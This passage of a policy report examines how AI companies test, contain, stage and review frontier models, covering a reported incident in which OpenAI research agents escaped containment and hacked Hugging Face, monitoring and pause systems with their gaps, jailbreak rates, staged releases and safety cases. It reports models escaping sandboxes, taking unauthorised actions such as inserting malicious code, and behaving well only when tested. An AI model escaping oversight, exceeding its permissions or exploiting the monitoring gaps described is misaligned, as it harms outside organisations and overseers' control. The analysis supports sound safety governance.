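| 9. Clear responsibilities | The significance of the May warning didn't reach the people leading the July response | Not met |
| 10. Subjects informed | Hugging Face had no warning | Not met |
| 11. Democratic approval | OpenAI made the decision itself | Not met |
| 12. Subjects have influence | OpenAI invited Hugging Face into its private evaluation programme only afterwards | Not met |
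| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Hugging Face had to fight off the agents as it would any intruder | Not met |
| 14. Protection of the vulnerable | Users whose credentials had already leaked had no extra protection | Not met |
| 15. Fair share of risks and benefits | OpenAI would gain the knowledge, while outsiders carried part of the risk | Not met |
| 16. Harm reversible or compensated | Companies can replace stolen credentials, but can't make published data secret again | Partly met |

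Of these failures, those of monitoring, containment and responsibility matter most, because they came first and led to most of the others. If containment had worked, OpenAI would have had no reason to ask Hugging Face for permission, just as a microbiologist doesn't ask the neighbours before growing each culture. Even so, biology gives outsiders some say in advance. American institutions with federal funding have long had to submit certain genetic experiments to a biosafety committee with at least two outside members who represent the surrounding community.

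The fifth condition deserves more weight than it usually gets in discussions of AI testing. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argued in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, that OpenAI relied on a single assessment at the start, although a long task can create new risks as it proceeds. He would reassess the test whenever the model gains a new ability or tool. The number of runs also matters. If each of the 898 tasks runs ten times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of escape per run, the chance of at least one escape is about 59 percent. This assumes the runs are independent, which they weren't in July, because an agent that found a way out could share it with the others.

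California argues in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. No court has decided the case yet. The general risk was foreseeable, since OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in May, but it is less clear that anybody could have predicted a coordinated attack on another company.

Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe accidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu, reports that Meta disclosed one in August, when it said one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company set up the test wrongly. Outside testers can catch what a developer misses, but each one also needs a secure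 place to run the model.

### The rules OpenAI has adopted since

OpenAI first extended its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company published in August alongside news of a training pause, describes a layered system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If they detect something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

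The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work, which would be within about an hour of detection. According to California, the Hugging Face attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

Monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The requirement covers all use with tools for Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

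In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different rules for three stages of a model's life. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no live internet access during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Training to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
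| External deployment | Products for customers | The same training and filters, plus investigation of suspicious users |

The protections change because the company knows more about a model at each stage. During research, it can't yet rely on the model to behave as intended, so it uses barriers. Research can also involve far larger set-ups than public use. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on a famous fluid-flow problem, as reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

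EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes the research rules in more detail. OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break through the barriers. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and output from the most capable research models also stops if that system fails. This is a sensible default because the experiment would otherwise continue unsupervised.

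Before employees can use a model in their everyday work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The model then gets access to much of what the research barriers blocked. For a company worried about sabotage or theft by its own models, this may be a bigger step than public release.

### What remains untested

The new rules would probably have shortened the July incident. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. The estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle something new.

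A better test came on 20 September, when an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞, the work didn't stop for another two and a half hours. The delay came from people deciding what to do, since the switch itself works in 35 seconds. The automatic pause removes this delay when a model reaches the internet, but staff still have to judge less obvious cases.

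Most tests of the barriers have used OpenAI's existing models as attackers. These tests can find faults, but a more capable model might find others. The same limit applies to any evaluation a model passes. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI did not claim its isolated systems were impossible to breach. Monitoring may also get harder if future models write down less of their reasoning, although the detectors that inspect internal activity don't depend on written reasoning.

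Tests before internal deployment can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a small internal trial of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring before it let some employees use the model again. This is a good example of responsible experimentation, since few people had access and the company could withdraw it. But the trial still exposed employees and company systems to the model before those failures were known.

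Nobody outside the companies can calculate an escape rate like the one for level 3 laboratories. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state alleges more than 80 escapes at OpenAI, but outsiders don't know whether those occurred in a thousand runs or ten million. California also accuses the company of withholding the full list of incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If OpenAI published the number of runs along with every escape and near miss, outsiders could see whether the new rules were working.

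OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four outside organisations, including METR, that will evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI has also proposed requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

The rules do least to protect people outside the company running the experiment. OpenAI says it investigates failures of its safeguards even when no harm results, and discloses them where possible and appropriate, so an affected company may hear about an experiment only after it has gone wrong. The attorney general's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), objects that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Companies could address part of this objection with fairly little effort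 by agreeing in advance on an emergency contact at each major hosting service, a deadline for warning anyone their models may have reached, and who pays for the clean-up.

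## Releasing a model in steps

Even well-contained experiments can't show a company what millions of strangers will do with a model. Drug makers have a similar problem, because no laboratory study can reveal every effect of a pill on people who are old, pregnant or taking six other medicines. So they give a new drug to progressively larger groups and decide after each one whether to continue. AI companies now release models in much the same way, although models differ from drugs in ways that make later steps harder to predict from earlier ones.

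### The phases of a drug trial

A drug that has passed laboratory and animal tests goes through three phases of human trials before a regulator decides whether to approve it.

| Phase | Main question | Typical number of people | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | 52% |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to work in patients, and at what dose? | Up to several hundred | 29% |
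| 3 | Does it work better than a placebo or the usual treatment, and what are the side effects? | 300 to 3,000 | 58% |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | No new participants | 91% |
| 4, after approval | Which rare or slow harms appear in ordinary use? | Several thousand in studies, plus everyone who takes the drug | |

These typical numbers of participants come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the success rates come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021). For that study, the trade association BIO and two research firms followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 48 drop out in that phase, 37 in phase 2, 6 in phase 3 and 1 at the regulator's review, which leaves 8. So about 85 of the 92 failures come before a large trial begins. Some of the failures are drugs that companies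 abandoned for commercial reasons.

The FDA can refuse a drug, and *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* reports that the agency has generally based approval on at least two well-controlled trials. Those trials are too small and short to reveal every harm. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported that most of them enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only an 18 percent chance of producing even one case (1 − 0.9998^1000), and doctors might attribute that case to bad luck. If a million people later took the drug, it would seriously harm about 200 of them.

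Surveillance therefore continues after approval. Doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and the FDA can order more studies, add warnings or seek the drug's withdrawal. To measure how much the trials had missed, Downing and colleagues (2017; abstract in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*) followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them, or 32 percent, had a safety event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

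Most of these events changed how doctors used a drug rather than ending its sale. There were 61 new boxed warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind, and 59 safety communications, but only three withdrawals. On this evidence, careful staging catches nearly all the drugs that turn out to be too dangerous to sell, but misses serious risks in about a third of those that remain.

Rushing approval may worsen drugs' safety record, though the evidence is mixed. Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many safety events among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit, but fewer than half as many among drugs it reviewed in under 200 days. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a later safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69 percent, but that figure includes milder warnings. At most 12 of the 52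 had any of the three kinds of event that Downing and colleagues counted.

### Five steps for a model

A cautious AI company can widen access to a model in five steps. Each step exposes the model to new people or conditions and makes the consequences harder for the company to undo.

| Step | New evidence | What the company can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves over long stretches of real work | All access, but not damage the model has already done |
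| Vetted testers | Whether skilled people can get past the safeguards | All access, but not what the testers have learned |
| Trusted users | How useful the model is in real organisations, and which honest requests it wrongly blocks | Access for one customer or all, but not the results they have kept |
| General access | Rare faults, unexpected uses and the methods of real attackers | Access for everyone, at a high cost to honest users, but not rival models trained on the outputs |
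| Published weights | What strangers can turn the model into | Only the company's own copy and its future versions |

Some models are only used internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff relied heavily on an unreleased model for coding, agentic tasks and data generation, and that the company had no plans to offer it to customers.

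Outside testers mainly look for jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get past a model's safeguards. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its staff, the US and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours looking for them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Within three days of the release, the US government had learned of a narrower one.

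### Checking the user instead of the question

Trusted access exists because a company often can't tell from a security question who is asking it. A bank's engineer and a thief may both want to know whether a flaw in the bank's software is exploitable. A filter can block both questions or let both through, whereas a company that knows its customers can help only the engineer.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides such customers into three tiers:

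- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised break-in tests. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they need evidence such as a professional accreditation or a redacted test report.
- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

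Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation, and by default it keeps records of use to check for violations. These checks are much better at establishing who somebody is and where they work than what they intend to do. Organisations also vouch for some of their own precautions, including background checks on staff.

Customers outside such a programme can be left without help during an attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the July attack by OpenAI's agents, but the models refused, so the company turned to an open Chinese model. The attack lasted about two and a half days, so even a two-day review would have been little use to a defender who applied after it began. Security teams need to enrol before they are attacked, and small organisations are the least likely to have done so.

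### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI carried out the first well-known staged release of a language model. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a version with 124 million.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics who worked on language, some of whom thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI at first just withheld the full model, and adopted the term "staged release" only in May.

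| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 24% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI used the time between releases to study the risks. It published samples of the larger models' writing and a simple detector so that other researchers could work on recognising machine-written text. It also gave selected institutions the full model to examine. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a survey rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the half-size version. OpenAI's improved detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

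In August, before OpenAI had released the full model, two graduate students from Brown University published their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models, and said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a staged release.

GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous, which made its staged release an easy test. The lack of misuse therefore can't show whether the delay prevented any. OpenAI also published the weights at every stage, so it could stop releasing stronger versions but couldn't take back those already out. Each stage offered a stronger model to the same audience. Companies now more often keep the model the same and offer it to more and more people.

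### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had no plans to release the model to the public. Instead, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to let the organisations behind the world's most important software use Mythos to fix that software before attackers had anything as good.

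Eleven partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

Mythos had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

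By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. In a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos reported 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

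Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some innocent reasons, such as the 90 days maintainers customarily have before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Restricted access gave defenders a head start in finding flaws, but that helps much less if nobody has time to fix them.

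Members of a private online chat group also got around the restriction on the day the model was announced, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used earlier leaks to guess where the model was located. The group reportedly had not used the model for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive at another company, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner firms probably had access. If 3,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent.

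Access then widened quickly:

- **2 June:** Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare.
- **9 June:** It released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with strong safeguards, to the public. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.
- **12 June:** It shut off both models after the US government imposed export controls.
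- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide, and selected US organisations had Mythos 5 again.
- **6 October:** Glasswing members began moving into the new Specialized Access tier, and other security teams could apply for the tiers below it.
- **November:** Vetted organisations gained access to Mythos 5.2, and the public to Fable 5.2.

The release of Fable 5 on 9 June is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which said a week earlier that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 passes risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had been testing these safeguards for weeks, so the earlier statement may have been caution about unfinished work.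 But outsiders couldn't see which result had changed the company's mind, and without a published criterion for release, they couldn't tell whether it had met its standard or relaxed it.

The suspension showed that a withdrawal can affect more users than intended. The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The suspension resulted from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could do the same, and that a retrained filter now stops the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic could make this trade-off within weeks because the model had stayed on servers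 that it or its partners controlled.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A drug is the same chemical in phase 3 as in phase 1, so evidence accumulates across the phases. With AI models, new versions and new tools make earlier evidence less relevant. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in less than eight months, about a sixth of the median time for a safety event to appear among drugs that have one.

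Patients in a drug trial are also meant to resemble the patients who will take the drug later, so if none of 3,000 has a certain side effect, its true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A company chooses vetted security professionals for early access because they are unlikely to misuse the model, so finding no misuse among 3,000 of them is almost no evidence about the public. Trusted users can expose accidents and false alarms, but evidence about malicious use has to come from testers who play the attacker, or from real attackers after general release.

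Attackers study a model for weaknesses and try again when they fail, whereas most illnesses don't adapt to a drug, though germs and tumours can evolve resistance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the new rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would still have a 59 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once, though OpenAI has other filters behind them. Attackers can also share a method that works, so one success may be repeated thousands of times, whereas one patient's allergic reaction doesn't cause another's.

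AI companies have some advantages over drug makers. They can record every request, while drug regulators depend heavily on doctors noticing a problem and reporting it. They can also change a hosted model for all users in an afternoon. They lose both advantages if they publish the weights, and neither helps much with harm already under way.

AI companies' gates have also rejected much less than those of regulators and drug companies. GPT-2, Mythos and Astra are the best-known models that developers held back because of danger, and all three reached the public in some form, GPT-2 after nine months and the Mythos class after nine weeks. Delay and added safeguards are real achievements, but AI companies have not yet shown that their gates can stop a product, as regulators and drug companies have by rejecting most of the products they consider.

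### Why published weights end the sequence

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy them. If the company that released them later finds a dangerous ability in the model, it can delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it can't find every copy or make anyone comply. It also can't force a repair on people who prefer the faulty version.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can remove the safeguards trained into them. *BadLlama* (2023) undid the safety training of one of Meta's published Llama 2 models for less than $200. People with a copy can also improve the model by training it further or connecting it to better tools, so a model that was harmless when published may not stay harmless.

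Limiting who may download a model's weights offers little protection. Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Anthropic could revoke the access that the chat group gained to Mythos Preview, but it could not have recalled a downloaded copy of the weights.

Publishing a model has benefits, as Hugging Face's defenders found when they couldn't get help from the restricted models. It also carries less risk if equally capable models are already available. A company can therefore wait until then to publish, as OpenAI ended up doing with GPT-2.

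That wait may be short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. On 1 September, less than five months after Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that published models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, though that estimate is for general ability and the lag in hacking may differ.

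The advocacy group ARI praised Anthropic's restraint but concluded that it was voluntary and would not bind the next developer. It also pointed to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. A staged release therefore gives defenders a few months at most before determined competitors catch up. The value of that time depends on how defenders use it, and as of May they had patched 75 of 530 flaws.

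### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some people at the leading companies now doubt that their best models should go beyond the first step, internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate over whether to keep future frontier models at that step. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had far more powerful models than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

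Internal use keeps a model away from most criminals. It also keeps rivals from training on its answers, which may slow the spread of dangerous abilities. These are strong reasons not to sell a model if the main worry is that customers will misuse it.

These reasons are much weaker if the worry is the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic earns its money from releasing models, but the record supports its claim. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

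A company that stops at internal use also gives up the evidence from the later steps. Nobody outside could find the next jailbreak, and the main judges of the model's behaviour would be the company's own staff, who have reason to want it to work. Meanwhile, the model could help build its successor. The gap between what the company has and what outsiders understand would then grow, and so would the company's advantage over everyone else.

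Mills reported an intermediate idea: companies keep the model and sell products built on it for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic's verification programme already allows something similar for security work. A firm's staff may use Claude on a customer's behalf if the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Mathematics suits this arrangement well because a customer can check a proof without access to the model that found it. But a hospital that wants its network searched for flaws would still have to give the model access to that network.

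## Who reviews the evidence and who can refuse permission

At most gates, for released models as well as internal ones, the evidence comes mainly from people who work for the company that wants to go ahead. A gate can still hold the company back if someone else checks the evidence and can refuse permission.

### What a safety case contains

Engineers in several dangerous industries present their evidence as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The case starts from a claim, such as a limit on the chance of a given disaster, and breaks it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The case's scope is the users, safeguards and period for which it holds. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

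A safety case is more demanding than a list of tests, because a developer can run every test on a list without explaining why passing them would show that the system is safe. It also goes further than a company's safety framework, which sets thresholds for all its models. A safety case concerns one model and has to justify the thresholds as well.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments. Nobody can know whether an argument is defensible until someone has challenged it, so a good safety case records the best objections, known as rebuttals, and the developer's replies.

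A developer can argue that a fairly weak model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. For a stronger model, Buhl and colleagues expected developers to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model wouldn't attempt it. Anthropic has already had to rely on its safeguards for known biological weapons, because it treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower biological threshold. An argument that the model wouldn't attempt harm is harder to support, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

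### A small safety case for Juniper

Suppose Juniper's developer wants to give the model to 200 security firms for three months. It decides that this access must not add more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The trial adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack |
| Argument | An attacker would have to gain access (5 percent), get past the safeguards before the company cuts off access (10 percent) and then succeed on that scale (10 percent). The chance of all three is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000 |
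| Evidence | Identity checks on the firms, attempts by outside testers to beat the safeguards, and attacks on simulated networks |
| Rebuttal | Outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, so the chance of access is closer to 50 percent. The total is then 1 in 200, five times the limit |
| Reply | The company adds monitoring that cuts the second figure from 10 to 1 percent, which brings the total back to 1 in 2,000 |

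The rebuttal changed the decision here, although it added no new test of Juniper. It could be extended to the second and third figures, which may also be too low, because people able to steal access are probably better attackers than average. The reply also needs evidence, since a tenfold improvement in monitoring is easy to claim.

Buhl and colleagues sketched a much stricter limit, a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Tests alone can't show that a model meets this limit. Testers who see no failures in n independent trials can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10 million per trial would take about 30 million trials without a failure. Most of the support has to come from reasoning about how a disaster would unfold. The sketch also requires the developer to write a new case once better tools or further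 training could have improved the model beyond a set buffer.

### The record in nuclear power and aviation

Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that companies were following design rules without assessing the safety of their own systems. British nuclear operators must write one for their plants, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can withhold permission if it finds the case inadequate. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government extended the method to offshore oil and gas.

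In January 2002, European controllers successfully reduced the minimum vertical separation between airliners at cruising height from 2,000 feet to 1,000. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic control across Europe, had first made a safety case with a numerical limit on the risk of collision. It could support the case by measuring how accurately aircraft held their height, and it kept measuring after the change. AI developers have no comparable way to measure most of their risks.

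Buhl and colleagues found that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective but that there is little empirical evidence for this. It is hard to say how much safety cases contribute because disasters are rare in the industries that use them, and because a nuclear plant with a safety case also has thick walls, trained operators and inspectors.

The best-known failure involved a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

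Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that preparing the Nimrod's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they looked for confirmation. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ endorsed the result without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave wanted future safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the aircraft, and he suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from looking for reassurance.

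An AI company whose last five models caused no catastrophe could easily make the same assumption about the sixth. Its tools can also produce hundreds of pages of plausible argument in an afternoon, so Haddon-Cave's preference for short documents matters more.

### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power.

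The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors the run. Staff look for flawed tasks that would let the model score well by cheating. They also keep tamper-proof records of every agent's actions so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI then challenges the argument. A colleague looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

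Individual vetoes stop more bad runs than a majority vote would. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, independently of the others. At least one reviewer will spot it 87.5 percent of the time, but a majority will spot it only 50 percent of the time. Vetoes also block more sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound runs, vetoes block 27 percent of them and a majority vote blocks about 3 percent. In practice, vetoes gain less over a majority vote because OpenAI's reviewers read the same documents and have the same employer.

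*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an earlier commentary on LessWrong, argued for vetoes by citing the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had advised against launching in the cold but couldn't forbid it. The example supports giving a veto to the people closest to the danger, but OpenAI gives it to senior leaders, at least one of whom is also responsible for research progress.

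The automatic pause stops the training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, even if staff are asleep or distracted. But acknowledging the alert is enough to prevent the pause, even if nobody has dealt with the problem. In the escape of 20 September, a person began checking within minutes and the work still ran for two and a half hours, so this rule alone would have made no difference.

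Other parts of the guidelines respond more directly to the Hugging Face attack. If staff discover a flaw that undermines a safety case, such as a new weakness in the containment, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies on that safety case. After a serious incident, the company should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

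Reviewers need to feel free to dissent, and a company has more influence over reviewers it can dismiss than over outsiders. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had abruptly dismissed all three of them from its safety staff and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. Their letter gives one side of a dispute, and they acknowledged that other versions were circulating.

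### Reviewers in order of independence

| Reviewer | What it sees | Who pays | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers and board | Everything in principle, though boards mostly see summaries | The company | Yes |
| Outside reviewer of a Risk Report | The company's written argument, sometimes with secret parts | The company or the reviewer's donors | No |
| Embedded evaluator | Daily work, systems and staff, as far as the agreement allows | The company, donors or government, depending on the scheme | Not unless a contract or law provides for it |
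| Government tester | The model and whatever the company shares | Taxpayers | Not by testing alone |
| Licensing authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers or compulsory fees | Yes |

**Company officers and boards.** *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) describes a safety advisory group at OpenAI that reported to the company's leaders and a board committee, and several review councils at Google DeepMind. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and its safety committee gained the power to halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, notes that safety is the one area where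 OpenAI's non-profit kept full control. The non-profit is therefore accountable for decisions such as how soon testing resumed before the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports in 2026, one every three to six months. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, unlike the testing documents for single models, these reports assess the company's overall risk and give its reasons for continuing. They cover public models and any internal model that adds significant risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report.

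The February version of the policy required outside review only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. A model was highly capable if it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic itself judged whether its redactions were significant. Williams and Freund concluded that the company would in effect be assessing its own work, although they welcomed the reports and knew of no other company that explained its decisions in such a structured way.

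Anthropic has also sought review when no rule required it. In 2025, METR examined a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but criticised parts of the argument.

An **embedded evaluator** is an outside examiner with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company. They can notice that a monitor is off or that staff are ignoring an alert, which a tester with ten business days of API access can't. OpenAI's four embedded organisations and the federal examiners proposed alongside a public hazard scale would work this way.

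The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at every operating power plant, and it limits how long each may stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the operator. On-site examiners can still miss problems. Dozens of federal bank examiners worked inside JPMorgan in 2012 while one of its trading desks built up losses of about $6 billion. An embedded evaluator who finds a fault can only report it, unless a contract or law attaches consequences to the report.

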